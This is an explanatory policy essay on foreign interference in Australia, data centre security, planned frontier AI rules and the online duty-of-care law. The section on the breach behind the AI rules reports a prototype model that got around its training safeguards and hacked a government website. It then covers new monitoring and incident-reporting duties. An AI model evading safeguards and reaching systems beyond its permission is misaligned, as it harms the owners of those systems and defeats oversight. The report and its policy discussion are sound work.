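Whether an insider's act counts as spying, sabotage or interference depends on the task. An engineer who copies files for a foreign government is spying, and one who disables the cooling system is committing sabotage. If the engineer is secretly paid from abroad to speak at council meetings, that is interference. The spy in Burgess's AUKUS case posed as a consultant and started by paying for harmless-sounding reports. Spies could use the same approach on a data centre's staff.

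The most valuable thing to steal from an AI data centre might be a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy and enough computers could run the model without paying to train it. The company that made the model couldn't see how they used it, so a stolen frontier model could be useful for later influence operations. Burgess isn't known to have mentioned weights specifically.

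In a November 2025 speech covered by the University of Queensland (2025), he also said foreign spies were increasingly targeting private companies, including their customer data. He said state hackers had stolen sensitive information from a major Australian exporter, giving their country a significant advantage in contract negotiations.

The best evidence on sabotage is the hack of an infrastructure provider that Burgess described in his June 2026 speech. SC Media's *ASIO establishes dedicated teams to counter nation-state cyber sabotage* (2026) adds that the hackers had obtained login details for active users, including IT professionals, and were mapping the network. ASIO thought the same state had compromised many countries in the region. Burgess did not say what kind of infrastructure the company provided, so the case shows that a state was preparing for possible sabotage in Australia,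 but not that it was interested in data centres.

### Who checks the owners and the sites?

Australia has two main controls on who owns sensitive sites and how they operate. The first is foreign investment screening under the Foreign Acquisitions and Takeovers Act 1975. The Foreign Investment Review Board advises the Treasurer, who can block a foreign investment or attach conditions to it.

Reforms that began in January 2021 added a national security test. Foreign investors must seek approval before buying a significant stake, usually 10 per cent or more, in a "national security business", whatever the price. The Treasurer can also review some investments that nobody had to declare. If a serious security risk emerges after approval, the Treasurer can impose new conditions or, as a last resort, order the investor to sell.

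Global Switch Ultimo, a Sydney data centre that held Defence files, shows how the conditions work. Chinese investors bought into its parent company in 2016, openly rather than through a front. The Department of Defence (2021) said the review board had placed strict conditions on the site's operations and security, and that its compliance team was monitoring them. It said conditions on foreign investments could include limiting the involvement of non-Australians and vetting individuals for security. Defence was still moving its remaining, less sensitive data elsewhere, so it evidently didn't want to rely on the conditions indefinitely.

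The second control is the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, which applies to Australian-owned sites as well as foreign-owned ones. Operators of critical data centres have to:

- give the government details of who owns and controls the site
- report the most serious cyber incidents within 12 hours
- keep a plan for managing risks from hackers, staff, suppliers and physical hazards

Parliament extended the law to data storage and processing in 2021, but the definition covers only data centres used wholly or mainly to serve governments or to handle important data for other critical infrastructure. A site that mostly trained an American company's AI models might fall outside that definition, even though its contents would be very attractive to spies. The minister can privately declare an individual site critical, so outsiders can't always tell which sites the law covers.

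Both controls work best when investors tell the truth. In Burgess's hypothetical, the investment is kept secret to make the buyer look harmless. An investor who conceals a foreign government's stake would probably be breaking the law, but officials would first have to discover the stake. The problem is much like attribution online, but the evidence is in bank records and company registers. The infrastructure law is more useful against insiders and hackers, because the site has to manage those risks whoever owns it.

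Even an Australian-owned data centre could depend on a foreign supplier's AI system. iTnews' *Foreign control of AI vendors a board-level risk, ASD says* reports that guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate treats foreign control of an AI supplier as a matter for company boards.

The government is also trying to encourage data centre construction. Regulators will give priority to proposals that best match the government's national expectations for data centres, according to an Australian Government announcement. In it, Tim Ayres, the industry minister, says having this infrastructure onshore "strengthens our security". This is compatible with Burke's warning that onshore capability becomes a target, because keeping data in Australia can reduce its exposure to foreign laws while giving foreign spies more reason to operate in the country.

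### The Coalition's case for building quickly

The opposition Coalition raised a different threat in July 2026. *AI rollout is a national security 'imperative'* (Brown, 2026) reported Paterson's argument that countries with their own AI would gain "a strategic and military edge", so authoritarian rivals might try to "throw sand in the gears" of Australia's rollout. Paterson also argued that Australia should not let foreign interference stop it from taking up the opportunities of data-centre investment.

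Paterson, by then the opposition's defence spokesman, was also arguing against burdensome AI rules two days before Anthony Albanese was due to give a speech on regulating AI. Business groups were lobbying against onerous requirements for data-centre developers. This gave the Coalition a political reason to make his security argument that week, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

Brown also quoted Jarryd Williamson, who directs the Menzies Research Centre, a think tank linked to the Liberal Party. Williamson's main evidence was one of the Chinese campaigns OpenAI exposed in June, whose operators posed as ordinary Americans and blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. In *We can’t let data centre fears become a national security vulnerability*, he also cited reports that Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media were telling Americans that the AI boom enriched corporations at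 the expense of families.

The campaign that used fake Americans was covert, and a similar one in Australia would be interference if a foreign power was behind it. But a state broadcaster that criticises data centres under its own name is only exercising foreign influence, even if its reporting is slanted.

Williamson predicted, without citing evidence, that Australia would be targeted too, saying there was "little reason to think Australia will be exempt". The American campaign shows that somebody in China considered the subject worth exploiting, but not that such campaigns work.

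Building data centres quickly wouldn't necessarily give Australia the "sovereign AI" that Paterson wants either. If Anthropic's planned site goes ahead, an American company will own the models in it. Prins Ralston of the Australian Computer Society made a similar complaint about Australia's reliance on decisions in Washington: "we don't have sovereignty. We have a lease."

### Suspicion of local objectors

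Opposition to data centres was growing across Australia by October 2026, according to The Queenslander's *Don't scare off data centre investment* (2026). The proposed Queensland site drew 595 public submissions that opposed it or asked for a delay over environmental concerns. Only two submissions outright supported it, Information Age said, citing Reuters. Neither Information Age's report nor the Coalition's argument includes evidence of foreign involvement in the submissions.

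In a September radio interview, the presenter suggested to Paterson that Chinese bots were driving opposition to data centres in America and, he would argue, in Australia (4BC, *Transcript*, 2026). Paterson replied "That's right". He acknowledged "legitimate concerns" about planning, water and electricity, but said foreign states used bots to "blow it out of proportion". He didn't give an Australian example.

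Accusations of foreign interference can do harm even when they are false. *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026) describes a case in Utah, where hundreds of people protested against a planned 40,000-acre data centre. The project's lead investor, the television personality Kevin O'Leary, then claimed to have "irrefutable" evidence that the organisers were proxies for the Chinese government. He later said he had "no evidence", and now faces a defamation lawsuit. Richards argues that objections are easier to dismiss once someone has linked them to a foreign power.

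Paterson's claim is more careful than O'Leary's because he accuses foreign states of exploiting a grievance, not residents of working for them. A council could still find it hard to separate local concern from foreign amplification. If a farmer posts about her water supply and 500 foreign accounts share the post, her concern is real even though some of the online support is fake. The council can ignore the shares and check how the data centre would affect the water supply.

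The same approach would work for formal submissions. If investigators found that a foreign operator had written 50 of the 595 submissions in Queensland, the other 545 would still need an answer. Williamson's proposal that agencies look for state-linked campaigns and "say so publicly when they find them" could also help objectors, if officials publish enough detail to show which accounts were fake.

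A foreign state might also want to suppress local opposition, especially if it secretly owned part of the project. It could pay for fake supporters or work through lobbyists who didn't know who their real client was. Transparency International Australia, an anti-corruption group, found that executives from ten major data-centre companies had held 119 meetings with officials over three years, and that the companies had used at least 64 lobbyists, Astro Awani reported. A hidden investor would have the same ordinary, legal ways to gain access to government, though the findings are not evidence of foreign interference.

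The clearest attempt by a foreign government to keep data centres out of Australia was made publicly, by the United States rather than China. On 20 November 2026, Donald Trump said American companies that built data centres abroad would face "a tremendous tax". Marles replied two days later that the companies had good reason to spread their infrastructure beyond the United States, and that Australia still wanted their investment.

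## What did Wong say Australia would do, and would it reduce interference?

Penny Wong promised stronger cyber defences, mandatory rules for frontier AI companies, and more cooperation with other countries on AI safety. On the day she spoke, the government also struck a deal to pass a law on the safety of online platforms. These measures might give investigators better evidence and make some hacking harder. They would probably do little against a foreign operator who runs a freely available AI model on his own computers and posts political lies, because none of them would bind him.

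### What Wong promised

In excerpts her office released before the speech, Wong said the government was "strengthening our critical technology, infrastructure and cyber resilience", Reuters reported. She also said it was legislating safety and security protections that every frontier AI company operating in Australia would have to follow. The government had announced these protections two weeks earlier but had not yet put them into law. Information Age reported that it planned to do so in 2027, along with creating a dedicated AI safety regulator and updating criminal laws.

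Wong promised that Australia would work with international partners so that the race to build frontier AI would not reward "speed over prudence". According to Xinhua, she said this would take more trust between countries, cooperation "when things go wrong" and a global response that matched the technology's power. She cited nuclear non-proliferation and online safety as precedents, saying Australia had already helped to shape the international order in both areas.

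None of these promises, as reported, mentions foreign interference. They seem to be mainly about accidents with powerful AI, attacks on computer networks and a reckless race between companies. A rule that dealt with all of those could be good even if it didn't stop any fake accounts. But because Wong warned about interference in the same speech, listeners could easily have assumed that the promises were her answer to it.

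### The breach behind the AI rules

The planned protections followed an incident in June 2026, when a prototype OpenAI model got around its safeguards during training and hacked into a government website, according to CNA's *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). The site was the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, according to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*. Its name suggests that it holds statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, rather than patients' files.

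The breach did not become public until September. In early October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, repeated the company's apology to the parliamentary committee on AI. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that he also described new monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. Kwon said OpenAI would support a law requiring companies to report such incidents.

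The committee wrote to the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, on 12 October with early advice. It wanted independent experts stationed inside the leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted an immediate review of how the government protects its own data. It thought any company wanting to train models in Australia should have to give security agencies early access to those models, and it proposed an ongoing parliamentary inquiry that could review new rules quickly.

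Albanese announced the government's plan on 10 November. White wrote that it would require AI developers to assess the risks of their systems, add security controls during development and use, and report incidents to officials. They would also have to let outsiders evaluate their models and keep disclosing their safety and security frameworks, which explain how they manage dangers. A new regulator would enforce these requirements and could impose what Xinhua called "significant penalties".

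If these rules had applied in June, OpenAI would have had to tell officials about the breach by whatever deadline the law set, and officials could then have checked other government websites for the same weakness. But rules written for a model that breaks into a website during training may not suit cases where a foreign power deliberately uses a model.

### The deal on online platforms

On the day of Wong's speech, the communications minister, Anika Wells, agreed with the Greens on terms for a digital duty of care. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming people. The deal ended months of negotiations between the government and minor parties, according to AAP's *Social media overhaul poised to pass as deal reached* (2026).

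The Senate passed the bill the next day by 36 votes to 23, and the House of Representatives approved it by 97 to 43, according to the American broadcaster ABC News (*Australia passes online safety law*, 2026). The duty takes effect in a year, so it should begin a few months before the federal election due in 2028.

Stan (2026) explains in *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* that platforms will have to find and reduce foreseeable risks, whereas regulators previously acted on harmful content after it had spread. Platforms must assess addictive features such as endless scrolling and give users an easily found switch to turn off algorithmic feeds. Companies must not let AI chatbots build emotional intimacy with children. The law exempts low-risk sites, such as a café's website.

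The Greens won two large changes. One raised the maximum fine from A$109 million to 5 per cent of a company's global revenue. For a company with revenue of US$100 billion, that is US$5 billion, roughly 70 times the original maximum. Actual fines may be much smaller. Wells noted that European courts tend to impose only part of the maximum under a similar law.

The other change lets people sue platforms that breach the duty. Tina Popa, who teaches law at RMIT, said the original framework gave people who had already suffered harm no dedicated right to compensation (So, 2026, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*). She thought private lawsuits would hold the largest companies to account more directly than regulators' fines.

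### Four measures against one campaign

The invented campaign against a candidate in a marginal seat is a useful test of these measures. In that campaign, a foreign ministry pays an overseas contractor to run 300 fake Australian accounts, and his AI agents make up a story about a hospital closing. His choice of AI model matters a lot for some of the measures and not at all for others.

| Measure | Whom it would bind | If he uses a commercial chatbot | If he runs an open model abroad |
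|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI rules, planned for 2027 | AI companies operating in Australia | Could produce evidence, if misuse counts as an incident | Almost no effect |
| Digital duty of care, from late 2027 | Online platforms and other services | Little effect on political lies, more on serious threats | The same |
| Stronger cyber defences | Depends on the programme | Some effect if he also hacks | The same |
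| Cooperation on AI safety | Governments that agree to it | Could speed up the sharing of evidence | Little effect if his own government won't help |

If the contractor's agents run on a commercial model from an American company that also sells to Australians, incident reporting would probably be the most useful of the planned duties, provided it covers misuse by customers. The company can see his prompts and perhaps his payment details, which police lack when they start from anonymous accounts. OpenAI already publishes some cases like this, but it decides which ones and when. A legal duty to report could get the evidence to ASIO before voting begins.

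However, the plan was a response to a model that hacked a website, and Parliament may define an "incident" as something of that kind. For foreign interference, that definition will matter more than the size of the penalties. The bill will also have to deal with the contractor being outside Australia. Unless it covers harm to Australians wherever the customer is, a company might argue that its Australian duties don't extend to what a customer does in another country.

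Independent evaluation would help less. An evaluator could test whether a model will help plan a network of fake Australians, and the company could train it to refuse. But ChatGPT refused to help plan the Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi, and the campaign went ahead anyway. The contractor could also break the work into requests that look harmless. A request for a short post by a mother worried about her local hospital might come from a novelist, a party volunteer or a real mother. Refusing all such requests would frustrate many honest users and only inconvenience the contractor.

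### If the operator runs his own model

Suppose the contractor downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can copy, and runs it on rented computers in his own country. The model's maker never sees his prompts, so it can't report them, and it can't close his account because he doesn't have one. The maker might have no business in Australia. Even if it followed every Australian rule before releasing the model, it couldn't take back the copies people had downloaded.

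Some operators already work this way, including the Russian network CopyCop, which uses Llama 3 models from 2024. Those models are no longer frontier AI in late 2026, and DC Weekly increased its output with even older software. Propagandists don't need the best model to write fake posts, so rules for frontier companies miss much of what they use.

Australia could require companies to test a model before they release its weights, or ban them from offering it to Australians. Testing might delay the release of open models that could run a whole campaign unsupervised. A ban would be nearly useless against the contractor, who would download the model elsewhere, and it would hurt Australian researchers and businesses that use open models lawfully.

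Strict rules for commercial models could make investigators' work harder. Musser's analysis suggests such rules might push more operators towards open models. The companies would then see fewer campaigns and have less evidence to pass on.

The planned security controls are more useful, because a foreign intelligence service that stole a frontier model's weights could use the model to run fake accounts and find weaknesses in computer systems. Australian rules could make such a theft harder if they apply wherever a company keeps its weights, which could be in another country.

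The parliamentary committee's proposal for early access to AI models might also help. Abigail Bradshaw, who heads the Australian Signals Directorate, said in September that Australia had an early warning system for cyber threats but no formal one for AI, according to Xinhua's *Australia missing early warning system for AI threats* (2026). If her agency could test a model before release, it might find that one person could use the model to run a thousand convincing fake Australian personas. It could then warn platforms and the electoral commission. But the committee tied early access to training in Australia, so its proposal wouldn't cover a Chinese company that trains its models in China.

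Wong's promise of stronger "cyber resilience" is too general to test closely, but better security could stop a foreign service from stealing a candidate's emails and leaking them during a campaign. It could also protect real people's accounts from hackers, who had supplied some of the accounts in the China-based network that posed as Sikhs. It would not stop a contractor whose Australian personas are all invented, or a regime that detains someone's relatives overseas.

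### Would the duty of care reach the fake accounts?

The digital duty of care looks more promising at first, because whatever model the contractor uses, he has to post on Facebook or a similar platform to reach voters. Facebook also has staff and advertisers in Australia, so a regulator can fine it without knowing who the contractor is.

But the duty seems to cover the wrong harms. It aims for a safe online environment in which Australians are "protected from seriously harmful material and conduct", according to The Point's *What is the Digital Duty of Care, and will it work?* (2026). *Digital Duty of Care*, the law firm Mallesons' summary of the draft bill, gives child exploitation and pro-terror material as examples. An invented story about a hospital is unlikely to count as seriously harmful.

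In September UTS (2026), the Sydney university, found little in the draft to suggest that the duty would extend in practice to risks to democracy or electoral integrity. Those risks are central to the European Union's Digital Services Act, an otherwise fairly similar law. The House of Representatives made 23 amendments to the Australian bill after that analysis. The changes that got the most attention in November concerned fines, lawsuits, children and hatred of women, and Parliament is unlikely to have added elections without the opposition drawing a lot of attention to it.

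An earlier version of the plan sounded broader. In May the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026) proposed requiring services to ensure that their features, including recommendation systems and "bot accounts", were safe. A duty to control bots could cover the contractor's 300 accounts because they are fake, whatever they post. But if "safety" means protection from serious harm, Facebook might have to act against bots that groom children and could still ignore bots that lie about hospitals.

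The switch to turn off algorithmic feeds could reduce the campaign's audience without anyone having to decide what is true. People who use it would presumably see mostly posts from friends, pages and groups they had chosen to follow. That would hurt the clickbait pages from Vietnam and Sri Lanka, which benefit when Facebook shows their posts to people who never looked for them. The switch would be less effective against the hospital story once Priya had shared it, because her neighbours had joined the group where she posted it. Many users will also probably never use it.

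The duty may be more useful against intimidation. Most people would consider it seriously harmful for a regime to send hundreds of violent threats to a protester in Melbourne. If the platform had ignored an obvious risk of this, the protester might be able to sue it, even if nobody ever identified the regime. A voter who believed the hospital story would find it much harder to show a court how she was harmed.

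UTS thinks the law covers too few risks, but broadening the duty would be politically difficult. Angus Taylor, the opposition leader, already calls the law a licence for "political censorship" and has promised to repeal it if his party wins in 2028. The American ambassador, David Brat, said that vague definitions of harm and huge fines would push platforms "to censor lawful speech", ABC News reported. Similar objections had led the government to abandon its misinformation bill exactly two years before the deal with the Greens, so it had good reason to leave political lies out of the new law.

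The parliamentary committee on AI has suggested a narrower approach. Its final report came out on 24 November with more than 40 recommendations, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. Remeikis (2026) reported in *Wong pleads for Australians not to abandon the US* that the committee recommended dealing with political deepfakes and protecting people's likenesses. A law like that could cover the fake images of Pauline Hanson, whoever made them, but it wouldn't cover the hospital story, which contains no deepfake.

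### Working with partners, and with China

Wong's diplomatic programme continues one Albanese took to the United Nations in September. He backed tighter AI safeguards and joined growing calls for human oversight, according to Information Age's *Albanese backs global push for tighter AI safeguards* (2026). That month, Donald Trump rejected calls for countries to rein in AI together. Albanese would keep pressing for guardrails anyway, according to AAP's *'Wait and see': PM unfazed by Trump call to let AI rip*.

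Trump's position is a serious obstacle because most of the leading AI companies are American. Australia can agree on principles with other middle powers, but those countries don't control the companies racing to develop AI. Australia also depends on the United States for its defence, and Remeikis reported that on the day of her speech Wong was pleading with Australians not to abandon the alliance, so she has limited room to confront Washington about AI.

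A slower race could still help counter interference. If more capable AI agents arrived two years later, platforms and police would have two more years to prepare. But a slowdown wouldn't remove the models that operators have already downloaded.

"Cooperating when things go wrong" may be the most practical part of the programme. If the contractor had an account with an American AI company, a bank in one country and servers in another, an agreement to share evidence quickly could save investigators months. Australia already exchanges intelligence with its closest allies, so the benefit would come mainly from including other countries and the AI companies. The contractor's own government would be unlikely to help, especially if it had hired him.

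Australia and China agreed to hold talks on AI after the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in November, 葉 reported. The talks could cover accidents, military uses or trade, none of which would necessarily affect interference. China also denies that it interferes in Australia, so its officials seem unlikely to negotiate limits on interference.

An older agreement suggests what the talks could achieve at best. In April 2017 Australia and China agreed not to use hacking to steal commercial secrets for their companies. In December 2018 Australia joined its allies in accusing hackers working for China's Ministry of State Security of stealing such secrets around the world. The agreement hadn't stopped the theft, but it let Australia accuse China of breaking a specific promise.

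### Is AI like nuclear material?

Australia has a strong record on nuclear non-proliferation. In 1996, India blocked negotiators in Geneva from adopting a treaty banning nuclear tests. Australia then took the text to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority. The next year Australia became the first country to bring into force the Additional Protocol, which gives international inspectors wider access to a country's nuclear activities. Australia also has the world's largest known uranium resources, and exports uranium only to countries that promise to use it peacefully and accept checks.

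These checks work because nuclear material is scarce and hard to make. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for a bomb. Producing that much usually takes an industrial plant. Inspectors can measure what goes in and out, seal containers and ask questions if material goes missing.

A model's weights are a computer file, so unlike enriched uranium, they can be copied. Copying them leaves the original in place, so an inspector who counted files would find nothing missing. Copies can reach 50 countries in a day, and each works as well as the original.

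The comparison works better for training new frontier models. Companies do this with very large numbers of specialised chips, in data centres that use as much electricity as a town. These sites are few and hard to hide. Governments could perhaps monitor them somewhat as inspectors monitor enrichment plants, and agree on tests that a new model must pass. That fits Wong's aim of discouraging "speed over prudence", but it wouldn't affect the contractor, whose open model runs on ordinary rented computers.

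Non-proliferation can also succeed without every country's cooperation. Four countries outside the main treaty have nuclear weapons, but many people still consider the treaty a success because most other countries never built any. But an agreement against covert AI campaigns would be much less useful to Australia if the only country that refused to sign were the one interfering in its elections.

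### The online safety precedent

Online safety is a closer comparison, since it also involves foreign companies and software. In 2015, Australia created an online safety regulator, now called the eSafety Commissioner, before most other countries had anything similar. Australia's best-known online safety law requires certain social media platforms to take "reasonable steps" to stop children under 16 from having accounts. The commissioner writes the guidelines on those steps, according to Fraser and Griffiths in *Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Bill 2024*.

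That law took effect on 10 December 2025, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Digital duty of care*. Denmark and Malaysia had already announced plans for similar restrictions, so Wong has some grounds for saying Australia influences other countries' rules.

The rules' effectiveness is harder to judge. On 1 July 2026, less than seven months after the age limit began, the House of Representatives passed a bill to strengthen its enforcement, according to Digital Policy Alert's *House of Representatives passed Online Safety Amendment* (2026). The government evidently thought the original powers were too weak, even against companies with known addresses and many Australian users.

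A dispute with X in 2024 showed another limit. Australia could control what a platform showed people in Australia, but had much less power over what it did elsewhere. After a 16-year-old boy stabbed a bishop in a Sydney church, the eSafety Commissioner ordered X to remove videos of the attack. X blocked them in Australia but refused to remove them worldwide. The Federal Court declined to extend a temporary order that would have made X hide them everywhere, and the commissioner soon dropped the case.

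That limit matters less for fake Australian accounts, because the aim is to protect people in Australia and Facebook could block the accounts there. It matters more for AI models, because blocking a chatbot in Australia would not stop a contractor in another country from using it to write posts aimed at Australians. Online safety is therefore a decent precedent for regulating platforms but a poor one for controlling the tools foreign operators use.

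### Can Australia shape a technology it can't operate?

Prins Ralston of the Australian Computer Society criticised Wong's ambitions, saying that "you can't shape a technology you can't operate". He found it strange that a country so reliant on offshore workers and foreign software said it would "help write the world's rules on AI", Information Age reported.

The nuclear precedent is a good reply to him. Australia helped write international rules about nuclear technology without ever having nuclear weapons or a nuclear power station, and it regulates social media without owning a major platform. But it had something to bargain with in both cases. On nuclear technology, it had uranium to sell and scientists who understood inspections. On social media, it had millions of users whom the platforms wanted to keep. In frontier AI it can offer customers and sites for data centres, which are useful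 but probably not enough to change how American and Chinese companies race each other.

Ralston is more convincing about enforcement. The new regulator will need staff who can tell whether an evaluation of a frontier model is any good, and those people could usually earn far more at an AI company. The AFP will need analysts who can link 300 fake accounts to one operator and explain the method to a jury. A law that requires AI companies to report misuse won't achieve much if the government has nobody who can interpret the reports.

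The government's best argument is that the alternatives are worse. In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI said they favoured slowing down. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for the digital economy, replied that he didn't want to leave the rules to the companies or to "the superpowers", according to Xinhua. Companies can change their minds, and Australians didn't hear about a June breach until September.

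Wells made a similar case for the duty of care: "If you build it, you should be responsible for its risks." This makes sense for foreign interference too, because Australia can't easily arrest the contractor and has to work through the companies between him and the voters. But so far it has mainly asked AI companies to prevent accidents and platforms to prevent other kinds of harm.

Two fairly small additions would make the new laws more useful against interference. They could require AI companies to report covert foreign campaigns aimed at Australians, in addition to security breaches, and require platforms to tell the electoral taskforce when they find networks of foreign accounts posing as Australians. The second rule would work even if the contractor ran his own model. Neither rule would require an official to judge whether a claim, such as the one about the hospital closing, was true.
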